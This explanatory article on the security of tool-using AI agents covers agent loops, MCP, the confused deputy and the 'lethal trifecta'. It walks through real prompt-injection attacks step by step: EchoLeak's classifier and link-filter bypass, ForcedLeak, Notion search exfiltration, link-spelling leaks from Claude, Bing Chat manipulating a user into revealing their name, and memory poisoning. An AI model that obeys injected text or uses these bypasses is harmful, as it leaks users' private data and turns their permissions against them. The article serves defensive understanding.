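# Agent Security: How Tool-Using AI Changed the Threats and Gave Rise to a Field

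## From models that answer to agents that act

Agent security is the work of protecting AI systems that act through tools, and protecting people and organisations from what those systems do. Each of these systems is built around a large language model, a program that by itself can only take in text and produce more text. When the model is used in a chatbot, a person reads its text and decides what to do. An agent instead passes some of the text to other software, which carries it out, for example by changing a file, sending an email or making a payment.

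The word "agent" has no settled definition. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, uses a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools for taking actions. This suited the study because its researchers could see individual actions but not the larger systems around them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, treats agency as a matter of degree, ranging from systems in which a developer fixes every step in advance to those in which the model picks the steps as it goes.

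In most of this usage, an agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model that fetches information or changes something. A program that always runs the same web search and then has a model summarise the results is not an agent in this sense, because its developer chose the steps.

### The context window and the agent loop

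A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the text it receives each time must include everything it needs to know about the task. Engineers call this text the context and measure it in tokens, each a short word or a piece of one. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one request, input and output combined. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

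The harness is an ordinary program that surrounds the model, assembles its context and acts on its replies. Bolin describes one turn of the harness's work, from a user's request to the agent's closing message. In his example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

1. The harness assembles the context. It puts in standing instructions and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected parameters for each. It adds a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then the current folder, and last the user's request.
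2. The harness sends all of this to the model, which generates a reply. The reply is either a message for the user or a tool call. Here it is a call, consisting of the name of a tool (`shell`) and a command that prints the contents of the README.
3. The harness reads the call and runs the command on the user's computer. The model has executed nothing. It wrote a piece of structured text, and the harness acted on it.
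4. The harness adds the call and the file's contents to the end of the context and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model continues from the longer context. It may write another call, say to edit the file, and then steps 3 and 4 repeat. When it writes an ordinary message instead, the turn is over.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Its final message is often a minor part of the result, since the user wanted the changed files.

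Much of the security research on agents concerns step 4. The README's text arrives in the same sequence of tokens as the standing instructions and the user's request. Codex labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should carry. But the labels also reach the model as tokens, so text that an attacker has placed in the input can work as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

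The harness resends the history with every call, so the context keeps growing, and a long job can fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the user started this by hand and the model wrote a summary. Codex now does it automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Either way, the agent continues from a condensed account of its own work, which can leave out details.

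Every action passes through the harness, which makes it a natural place to log, check or block actions, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. People define the harness differently. Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" interchangeably. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, counts nearly everything outside the model. In ITmedia's conference report *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所*, he lists the loop, the routing of tool calls, context, memory, permissions, retries after errors and the sandbox. A sandbox is a closed-off area where a program can run without reaching the rest of the machine. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

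### Tools, memory and sub-agents

Kim and colleagues divide tools into two kinds. Retrieval tools collect information, for example by searching the web or reading a file. Execution tools change something, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. The division helps in judging how much damage a bad tool call could do, but the two kinds overlap, and a shell can do both jobs. Even loading a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the address in that request can carry information out.

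An agent's tools depend on where it works. Web agents operate a browser and read whatever is on the sites they visit. Coding agents work with a developer's files and can run programs. Computer-use agents operate the buttons and menus of ordinary applications, either through the screen or through interfaces built for accessibility software. They can therefore reach most of what their user can.

The context is an agent's short-term memory and disappears when the session ends. Some agents also have persistent memory, a store of notes and past actions that lasts across sessions. The harness usually keeps these notes as vectors, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning near one another, so it can find the ones relevant to a new task. It adds what it finds to the rest of the context, so an error in the store can keep influencing the agent long after the error's original source is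 gone.

In a simple agent, one model both plans and acts. In more elaborate designs, a planner breaks the task into steps and a separate actor carries them out one by one. To update a file, for example, the planner works out the steps, and the actor calls a tool to read the file, generates the new text and calls another tool to write it. A planner can also give part of the job to a sub-agent, which runs its own loop with its own context and returns a result. The parent agent receives that result much as it would receive a tool's output. Sub-agents can have their own sub-agents, and several can work at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heaviest users among the company's own staff regularly ran more than 60 hours of Codex work in a single day, spread over many parallel agents.

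### How models came to use tools

The loop came before the products. *ReAct*, published by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in October 2022, prompted a language model to alternate written reasoning with actions, such as searching Wikipedia, and fed each result back into the prompt. In *Toolformer*, published in February 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text.

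Products followed within weeks. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services. The same month, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal set by the user. It drew enormous attention but often got stuck. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its developer interface. Developers could now describe a function to the model and get back its name and arguments in a fixed format, whereas earlier harnesses had to extract the call from free-form text.

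Developers still had to connect each model to each service separately. With *n* models and *m* services, that meant up to *n* × *m* connections, as ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* explains. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. If each model and each service implements the standard once, the work falls towards *n* + *m*. Five models and forty services would need 45 implementations instead of up to 200 separate connections.

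The program on the service's side is an MCP server, though it may run on the user's own computer. It gives the harness a list of its tools and their descriptions, which the harness puts into the context. When the model writes a call to one of these tools, the harness passes the call to the server and brings back the result. In Bolin's example, a weather tool from an MCP server appears in the same list as the built-in shell. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025.

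MCP had few uses at first. David Soria Parra, one of its creators, recalled in a September 2026 talk that models in late 2024 could not work for long without a person, and that developers could build little more than demonstrations. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* reports his explanation of why coding agents came first, in 2025. Compilers and automated tests check a program without human help, so a model could use their output to correct its mistakes. Anthropic released Claude Code in February of that year, and OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April. Browsing agents also appeared that year, including OpenAI's Operator in January.

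In October 2025 Anthropic introduced skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task, such as filling in a company's expense forms. A tool, by contrast, gives the agent a new function. Third parties write both tools and skills, and both add text to the agent's context, so both have become routes for attackers.

The best first-hand data on how agents use their tools comes from Anthropic, which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of its models in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figures are imperfect because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls,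 and some of the riskier actions were probably tests. Sampling by call also gives more weight to jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits.

Even if only a small share of agents' actions are irreversible, the total can be large. ITmedia reported that Claude handled more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP-compatible connectors in the first quarter of 2026. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, that would be nearly ten million a month. The percentage and the call count cover different traffic, so this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

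Use has grown since then, and the jobs have become longer. By May 2026, about a quarter of the individual Codex users in an OpenAI sample had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI calls these estimates directional. In July, the company claimed 10 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). In December, it extended its always-on personal agents, called dots, to the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI сообщила о более чем 100 млн платных пользователей ChatGPT* (2026), a dot watches its user's email and calendar unprompted. With permission, it logs in to websites using stored passwords, and it can pay for purchases once the user confirms each one.

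### Some terms from computer security

Security engineers classify harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. An agent that reads a small firm's email and calendar and can send messages would breach confidentiality by forwarding the payroll to a stranger.

Integrity means that data and actions stay correct and that nobody alters them without authority. It can fail without an attacker. ITmedia retells a hypothetical case from Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation, in which a customer-support agent refunds $4,800 for a $48 order. The order record correctly lists the price as 4,800 cents, but the model drops the unit when it writes the tool call, so the payment goes out in dollars.

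Availability means that a system works when people need it. If someone floods the firm's inbox with junk until the agent uses up its daily budget, that is an attack on availability, even if no secrets leak and no records change.

A privilege is a permission that a program holds. The office agent's permission to send mail in its owner's name is one, and permission to delete messages would be another.

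A threat model specifies what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can see and do. For the office agent, the aim might be to protect the contents of the inbox from an attacker who can email the firm but cannot read its replies or access its software. If the attacker were instead a disgruntled employee with a password, the same agent would need different defences.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can reach it. For the office agent, it includes every incoming message, attachment and calendar invitation. Kim and colleagues compare two extremes. In a simple chatbot, the only path for an attack runs from the user's input to the model's output. In a system of several agents, an attacker can target the models, the shared memory, the tools or the outside environment, and can also work through the connections between them.

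## Why executing a model's output changes the risk

A language model that follows the wrong person's instructions is a nuisance in some programs and a serious danger in others. In *Prompt injection*, Simon Willison (2023), a software developer who had coined the term the year before, gave a harmless example. He set up a small program that asked GPT-3 to translate its user's text into French. When he typed a request for pirate English, GPT-3 produced that instead. This did no harm because only the person who had asked for the result saw it. Willison argued that such attacks stop being harmless once the model can search, send requests to other services or run code, as it could in Auto-GPT and ChatGPT's plugins.

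The argument has four premises.

1. A chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it.
2. A tool call has an effect as soon as the harness executes it, and the harness uses real credentials, such as the user's login to a mail server.
3. Agents read material by people other than their user, including web pages, incoming email and files from shared code repositories.
4. Models do not reliably separate that material from the instructions they should follow, because both arrive in one sequence of tokens.

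Someone who can place text where an agent reads it may be able to make the agent act with the user's permissions, without needing a password or access to the user's computer.

The argument depends on all four premises. If an agent read only its user's words, only the user could misdirect it. If models never mistook text on a web page for instructions, an attacker could still use a page to mislead an agent with false facts, but not to give it orders. If no software executed the output, the attacker would get only a strange answer, as Willison did.

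In a 2023 Auto-GPT vulnerability that Kim and colleagues analyse, the agent fetched a web page containing an attacker's instructions. The model then wrote a call to run Python code, which overwrote the file that configured Auto-GPT's sandbox. At the next restart, Auto-GPT launched the attacker's version of the sandbox, which gave the attacker a way into the host computer. The developers fixed this by making the file read-only. A web page could still induce the model to try to overwrite the file, but the attempt would fail. Kim and colleagues studied five Auto-GPT vulnerabilities and found that every patch limited the consequences without removing the cause.

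Attackers can also use text other than web pages. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) summarises security researcher Adnan Khan's account of an attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent. The attack began with an injection in the title of an issue, a bug report or request filed on a project's public page. An AI system that sorted the issues read the title, and the attack eventually reached the software Cline ships to its users.

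The conclusion includes "may" because an attack can fail. The model may ignore the text, the agent may lack the necessary tool, or other software may block the call. Models have also become harder to fool. In August 2026 Anthropic published a commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts worked against three of its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, where an automatic check approves actions in place of the user. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any such check could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks routine. If results like Anthropic's hold up against attackers who adapt, they will weaken the premise about models but not the other three.

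### The confused deputy

Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that lets the wrong person use its authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells a story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates users' code into a form the machine can run.

1. The compiler sat in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
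2. Tymshare's engineers also made the compiler record which language features people used, in a statistics file in SYSX. So that it could write this file, they gave it permission to write to any file in the directory.
3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler write over the billing records.

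The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy attributed this to the compiler having authority from both the user and the engineers, with no way to indicate whose authority it was using when it opened a file.

The obvious fixes did not work. A check for the name SYSX would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a check for the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The engineers then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so someone without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

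An email agent fits much of this pattern. It has its owner's permission to read and send mail, and a stranger does not. If a stranger's message leads the model to write a call that forwards a contract, the mail server receives a valid request from the owner's account and carries it out. Hardy also noticed that the compiler's code was correct when his colleagues wrote it and became wrong when they added the permission. Similarly, a safe agent can become unsafe when its owner connects another tool, even though nobody has changed the model or the harness.

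The repair that works for the compiler only partly works for an agent. The compiler ran fixed code, in which one part wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model produces its next tool call from everything in its context, and the call doesn't record whether the owner's request or the stranger's message led to it. Capabilities still help, because they limit what the agent can reach. But an agent that has to read the inbox and send mail must hold capabilities for both, and an injected instruction can make it send the inbox's contents to someone else.

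An attacker can also ask an agent for anything its tools allow, whereas Tymshare's user could supply only a file name. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore equates the worst case with giving the attacker direct access to those tools. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but can only make attacks on a model rarer and less damaging. He offers this as a judgement about current models and does not prove it. It applies only to the model itself, since ordinary software around it can still refuse a call.

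### Seven design dimensions

Kim and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and break the difference between a chatbot and an agent into seven dimensions, each running from less to more flexible. The table compares a plain chatbot, which sits at the bottom of every scale, with a coding agent. In the survey, Kim and colleagues rate the coding agent Cursor at the top for access sensitivity and action. The remaining entries apply the survey's definitions to a typical product with MCP servers connected.

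| Dimension | Plain chatbot | Coding agent | Main effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust: whose data the system reads | No external data | Project files, documentation, packages and web pages, many by strangers | More ways in |
| Access sensitivity: what private data it can reach | None | Source code, and often passwords and keys stored near it | Worse damage |
| Workflow: who decides the order of steps | One reply per message | The model, as it goes | Easier to redirect |
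| Action: what it can do besides write text | Nothing | Read and change files, run commands | Worse damage |
| Memory: what it keeps | Nothing | The session, and in some products notes that persist | More ways in |
| Tool: which tools it can call | None | A built-in shell and whatever servers the user adds | More ways in |
| User interface: how people deal with it | Text only | Terminal, code editor or interactive web page | Worse damage, and new channels for attack |

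The last column is based on the survey's analysis of how attacks work. It does not measure how much risk each step up a scale adds, so seven high entries do not mean a system is seven times as dangerous.

The dimensions are separate in principle but tend to change together in practice. Connecting an email account lets an agent read strangers' text, access private data and send messages, which raises input trust, access sensitivity and action at once. On the survey's scale, higher input trust means that the system accepts less trustworthy data. A product can also be high on one scale and restricted on another. The version of Codex that Kim and colleagues examined ran shell commands in a sandbox with no network access by default, and it had to ask the user before running a command outside it.

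Few current chat products are as plain as the one described in the table's middle column. Willison notes that by mid-2026 ordinary Claude chat could draw on memories of earlier conversations and fetch web pages. Those two abilities alone move it up at least four of the scales.

### An email assistant in eight versions

For data theft, most of the danger comes from one combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave that name to a system with three capabilities:

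- It has access to private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate externally in some way that could carry the data out.

An email assistant can have or lack each one, which gives 2³ = 8 versions. A normal inbox contains private data, and it also contains untrusted content because anyone can write to it. Versions with only one of the two must read something else, such as the owner's own notes or public newsletters. The last column covers a different harm and assumes that the assistant also has a tool for deleting mail.

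| Private data | Untrusted content | External communication | What the assistant does | Can a stranger steal private data? | With a delete tool, can a stranger get mail deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Corrects text its owner types | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Searches the owner's own notes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Summarises public newsletters on screen | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Sends messages its owner dictates | No | No |
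| Yes | Yes | No | Summarises the inbox on screen | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Emails extracts from the owner's own notes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Emails newsletter summaries to colleagues | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reads the inbox and sends replies | Yes | Yes |

Only the full-featured assistant at the bottom makes theft possible. In one of Willison's examples, a stranger emails the assistant, claiming that its owner wants it to forward his password-reset messages to a given address and then delete them. The attack fails if the assistant lacks any one of the three capabilities. An assistant that never reads strangers' mail does not receive the instruction, one without access to private data has no reset messages to forward, and one that cannot communicate externally cannot send them.

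An assistant with a "no" for theft can still cause harm. The version that emails newsletter summaries could send a scam to the owner's colleagues in the owner's name. The one that summarises the inbox on screen could display a false warning with a fraudster's telephone number. An assistant that emails extracts from notes could send them to the wrong address even without an attacker.

The theft column also holds only if the missing capability stays missing. Suppose an assistant with persistent memory reads newsletters on Monday, then handles private mail on Tuesday with the newsletters switched off. An instruction it read on Monday can still affect what it does on Tuesday. The Frontier Model Forum warns of injections that spread through memory in this way. Limiting the assistant to mail from known senders can fail too, because an attacker can take over a known sender's account.

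Willison's 2025 article names 17 products and features in which people had found this kind of data theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They cannot do that when users combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages. A single MCP server can even supply all three capabilities. GitHub's could read private code and public issues, which an attacker might have filed, and could create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that could make the private code public.

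A deletion attack needs only untrusted content and a delete tool. In Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the attacker emails the assistant an instruction to delete all of its owner's messages. Nothing has to leave the mailbox, so removing external communication gives no protection, and four of the eight versions are exposed.

Willison (2025) acknowledges this limit in *New prompt injection papers*. He says that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomes a proposal from Meta that also counts the ability to change things. If changing things becomes a fourth capability, there are 16 possible assistants, one for each combination of capabilities. A stranger can steal data through two of them and delete mail through four. One assistant is in both groups, so five of the 16 are open to at least one of the attacks.

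### Images, searches and pasted code

Many chatbots' answers can have effects before a person acts on them, contrary to the first premise. Chat programs commonly display a model's text as a formatted page, and if the text includes an image by giving its web address, the program fetches the image automatically. If an injected instruction has led the model to put private details into the address, the fetch sends them to whoever runs that site, without the model calling a tool or the user clicking anything. Willison's April 2023 article credited Roman Samoilenko with finding a leak of this kind in ChatGPT. Johann Rehberger later made Google's Bard send information out too, although, as the blog Second Thoughts notes, a chatbot can in theory only display information to its user.

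The same weakness appears in agents as well as chat. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to its own user without approval. In May 2026 Willison relayed a report that these emails could contain external images, so opening one could leak data even though the email never left the user's mailbox. The leaked data could include links for downloading the user's files without a login.

Even a plain text terminal can act on what it displays, because it interprets certain hidden character codes as commands to move the cursor, change colours or clear the screen. Kim and colleagues describe another Auto-GPT flaw that let a web page pass such codes through the agent to the terminal, without the model having to follow any instruction. The codes could hide a command that had already run, or trick the operator into approving a malicious one by changing what they saw.

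A read-only tool leaves stored data unchanged, but an agent can still leak data through it, because search queries and requests for web pages can carry information out. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported an attack on the agents in Notion, an app for notes and documents. Invisible text in a PDF led the agent to collect a company's client data, put it into a web address, and pass that address to its search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the data reached the attacker's server.

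Anthropic had anticipated this problem in Claude's web-fetching tool. The tool would open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page it had already fetched linked to it, so Claude could not compose a new address containing secrets. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used the links on fetched pages to get around this protection. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and text that persuaded Claude to find its user's profile by spelling out a name, one link at a time. The sequence of page requests gave him the user's name, home city and employer. A free choice among 26 links can carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so eight requests can carry nearly 38 bits even though the attacker wrote every address in advance. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

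Sometimes a person runs the model's output, as when a user asks a chatbot how to install some software and copies the suggested command into a terminal. Unless the user understands the command well enough to check it, the result is much the same as if an agent had run it. Sometimes the attacker does not need an injection. Models occasionally invent the names of software packages, and Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious packages under the names that models invent most often.

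The Anthropic article that Willison discussed in August 2026 gives evidence of how closely people check commands. It reported on 1,053 paid testers who had to approve a coding agent's commands as they worked. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers may take less care than they would with their own files, and Anthropic was using the result to promote its automatic check, which it said would have blocked 89% of the same actions. Approving a command also takes less effort than copying and pasting it. Still, the refusal rate was too low for human approval to count as a reliable barrier.

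### Whether the line is sharp

The line between acting and answering is fairly sharp for a single piece of output. Output counts as acting if software does something with it before a person has decided anything, as with an image address in a chat window. If a person decides first, as with a paragraph of advice, it counts as answering.

The risk differs by degree between products, partly because the software that acts on a model's output ranges from an image loader, which can leak a few words, to a shell, which can do almost anything its user can. It also depends on the person deciding whether to act on the output, who may read it carefully or approve it by reflex.

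There is still a case for treating agents differently, but its first premise should be that a model's output takes effect when a person *or a program* acts on it. A designer therefore has to look for every program that processes the output, including those that nobody thinks of as tools. For example, a chat window that loads remote images while the model has a mailbox in its context can leak more data than a coding agent whose sandbox has no network connection, even though only the coding agent runs commands.

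## How text that an agent reads becomes an instruction

Most of what an agent reads is material for its task, such as a customer's review or a supplier's email, and nobody intends the agent to follow instructions in it. Models sometimes do so anyway. People have exploited this since 2022, when language models had few tools and the results were mostly jokes.

In a prompt injection attack, a model follows text in its input as an instruction, even though the person who put the text there had no authority to instruct the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it where the application will read it while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. Without touching the recruiter's software, an applicant adds hidden text to a CV that tells the model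 to approve it for interview.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, often by inventing a scenario in which the model has no restrictions. An injected instruction may not break any of the developer's rules about content. Forwarding a contract is a normal request when the owner of the mailbox makes it, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop it from following the same request from a stranger. People sometimes confuse the two terms. For example, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, lists a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak among its examples of prompt injection.

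### From a translation prank to other people's web pages

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted prompts asking GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore its directions and output a taunt, and the model did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks, but the attack still worked. The next day, Willison (2022) named the weakness "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He considered it a security flaw because developers were already selling software that joined their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

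That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. Proposed fixes also failed quickly. Goodside suggested putting the user's text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way around it. Others proposed using a second model to detect attacks, and Marco Buono wrote an injection that also told the detector to report nothing. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but not this one.

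In all these cases, the attacker wrote to the model directly. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. They also tested Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They steered it with instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display.

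One demonstration imitated a government trying to identify a journalist. The hidden text was an instruction to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. In one session, the researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about plans for the next day, moved on to the user's work, and then asked whether the user wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it offered a link containing a "code" based on that name. The researchers had not told it to use any of these techniques.

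Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed a jailbreak but followed the jailbreak when it came from a web page. Microsoft filtered what users typed but not what the model retrieved. The researchers showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. Their injections into GitHub Copilot's code suggestions were much less effective in larger programs.

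### One sequence of tokens

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant what a supplier has said about delivery dates. The harness joins the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, the employee's question and the text of three emails into one sequence of tokens. Writing *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's request and *d* for the retrieved text, the model computes

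P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*)

and repeats the calculation for each token of its reply. A safe assistant would let *d* affect what the answer says about delivery dates but not which task the model carries out. Nothing in the formula imposes that restriction. Training a model to respect role labels, such as those in Codex, produces only a learned tendency, which depends on the wording and the surrounding text.

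Small changes in an injection's wording can greatly affect how often it succeeds. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that an injection against GPT-4o succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed the model as "the model", but in only 23.7% when it called it Claude, the name of a competitor's model. In a program that separated commands from data by fixed rules, the name used in a command would make no difference. The paper also found that injections worked best near the end of a tool's output.

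### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on websites that use databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a site builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can enter a "username" with punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a command to delete the table of users. The database runs the command because it arrives as part of the query.

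Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the username belongs, and sends the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value, whatever characters it contains.

In 2022 Willison hoped for an interface to language models that worked like parameterised queries, with one field for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought a true equivalent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

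In December 2025 David C argued that the comparison had become dangerous. A database separates instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. A language model makes no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to prioritise instructions are all attempts to impose one. He thinks these methods can make attacks harder, but he warns against products that claim to stop them. He is also wary of filters for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

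David C worries that security teams who think of prompt injection as another SQL injection will wait for a complete fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases, and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software. If he is right that prompt injection will have no equivalent of parameterised queries, better defaults will have to limit what an injection can do.

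He could turn out to be wrong if someone designs a model that processes instructions and data through separate channels. Even that would not fully solve the problem, because many useful tasks require outside text to determine part of an action. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, so it has to take the amount and the recipient from the file. An agent that ignored every command in the file could still pay a forged bill. Parameterised queries work as well as they do partly because websites don't need usernames to determine what happens next.

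### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their email, files and chats and adding it to the model's context. Only employees can query it, but the material it retrieves may include emails from outsiders. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, used this to build an attack they called EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

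1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections, but the researchers worded theirs as instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. The email waits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. Copilot looks for text related to the user's question, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on several common workplace topics.
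3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those topics. The harness puts the email into the context along with internal material. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information it can find and writes it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites from its answers. Its filter recognised the usual notation for a link but missed a less common one. The researchers used that notation for an image, which a browser fetches without a click.
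5. The browser would load images only from domains on a list approved by Microsoft. One of them hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. The browser contacted the Teams service, which contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data.

The email also told its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not name it as a source. Reddy and Gujral say the user would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image. Copilot could not send email by itself, but the attack still worked because the browser and the Teams service sent the data.

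"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email or click a link, though someone still had to ask Copilot a question. When EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) noted that similar leaks had already turned up in a dozen products, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or could extract only very restricted data. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer.

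Aim Labs reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot began removing images and the less common kind of link from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using messages from outside the organisation in certain contexts. These changes limit what reaches the model from outside, but they don't stop it from following instructions in an email it does read.

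A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described layered defences to prevent, detect and limit injections. They included deterministic blocking of known methods for extracting data, which does not cover unknown methods. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a new attack on Copilot's enterprise search that combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. The attack required one click and could expose emails, login codes and private files. Microsoft has also patched this vulnerability, according to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

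Ravia wants defences to look for what he calls an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. His company sells software for this purpose. The idea describes EchoLeak well, but in ordinary work it is hard to tell what a user has consented to. A user who asks for a reply to a supplier's email probably wants the assistant to look up internal prices if the supplier asked about them.

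ForcedLeak, which Noma Security disclosed in September 2025, followed a similar route through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for sales and customer-service agents. Many businesses put a Salesforce form on their websites so that potential customers can leave their details. Noma put instructions in the form's description field, which had room for 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent also followed the instructions, collected customer records and put them into the address of an image on a domain that Noma controlled. Noma had bought the domain for about five dollars after its registration lapsed, while it was still on Salesforce's list of approved domains. Salesforce took back the domain and began restricting its agents' output to a list of trusted addresses.

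### Injections that persist and spread

An injection in an email or on a web page normally stops working once the text leaves the agent's context, but persistent memory can bring it back. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with their mock assistant, which could save notes.

The assistant first read a page containing an injection, which led it to save part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the previous conversation. It then read the note and followed the instructions again. The only effect was a pirate accent, but the same method could have delivered longer instructions. This technique is now called memory poisoning. In September 2024, Johann Rehberger demonstrated it in a real product by planting a false memory in ChatGPT that made its Mac app send later conversations to his server. OpenAI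 then blocked the app from sending data that way.

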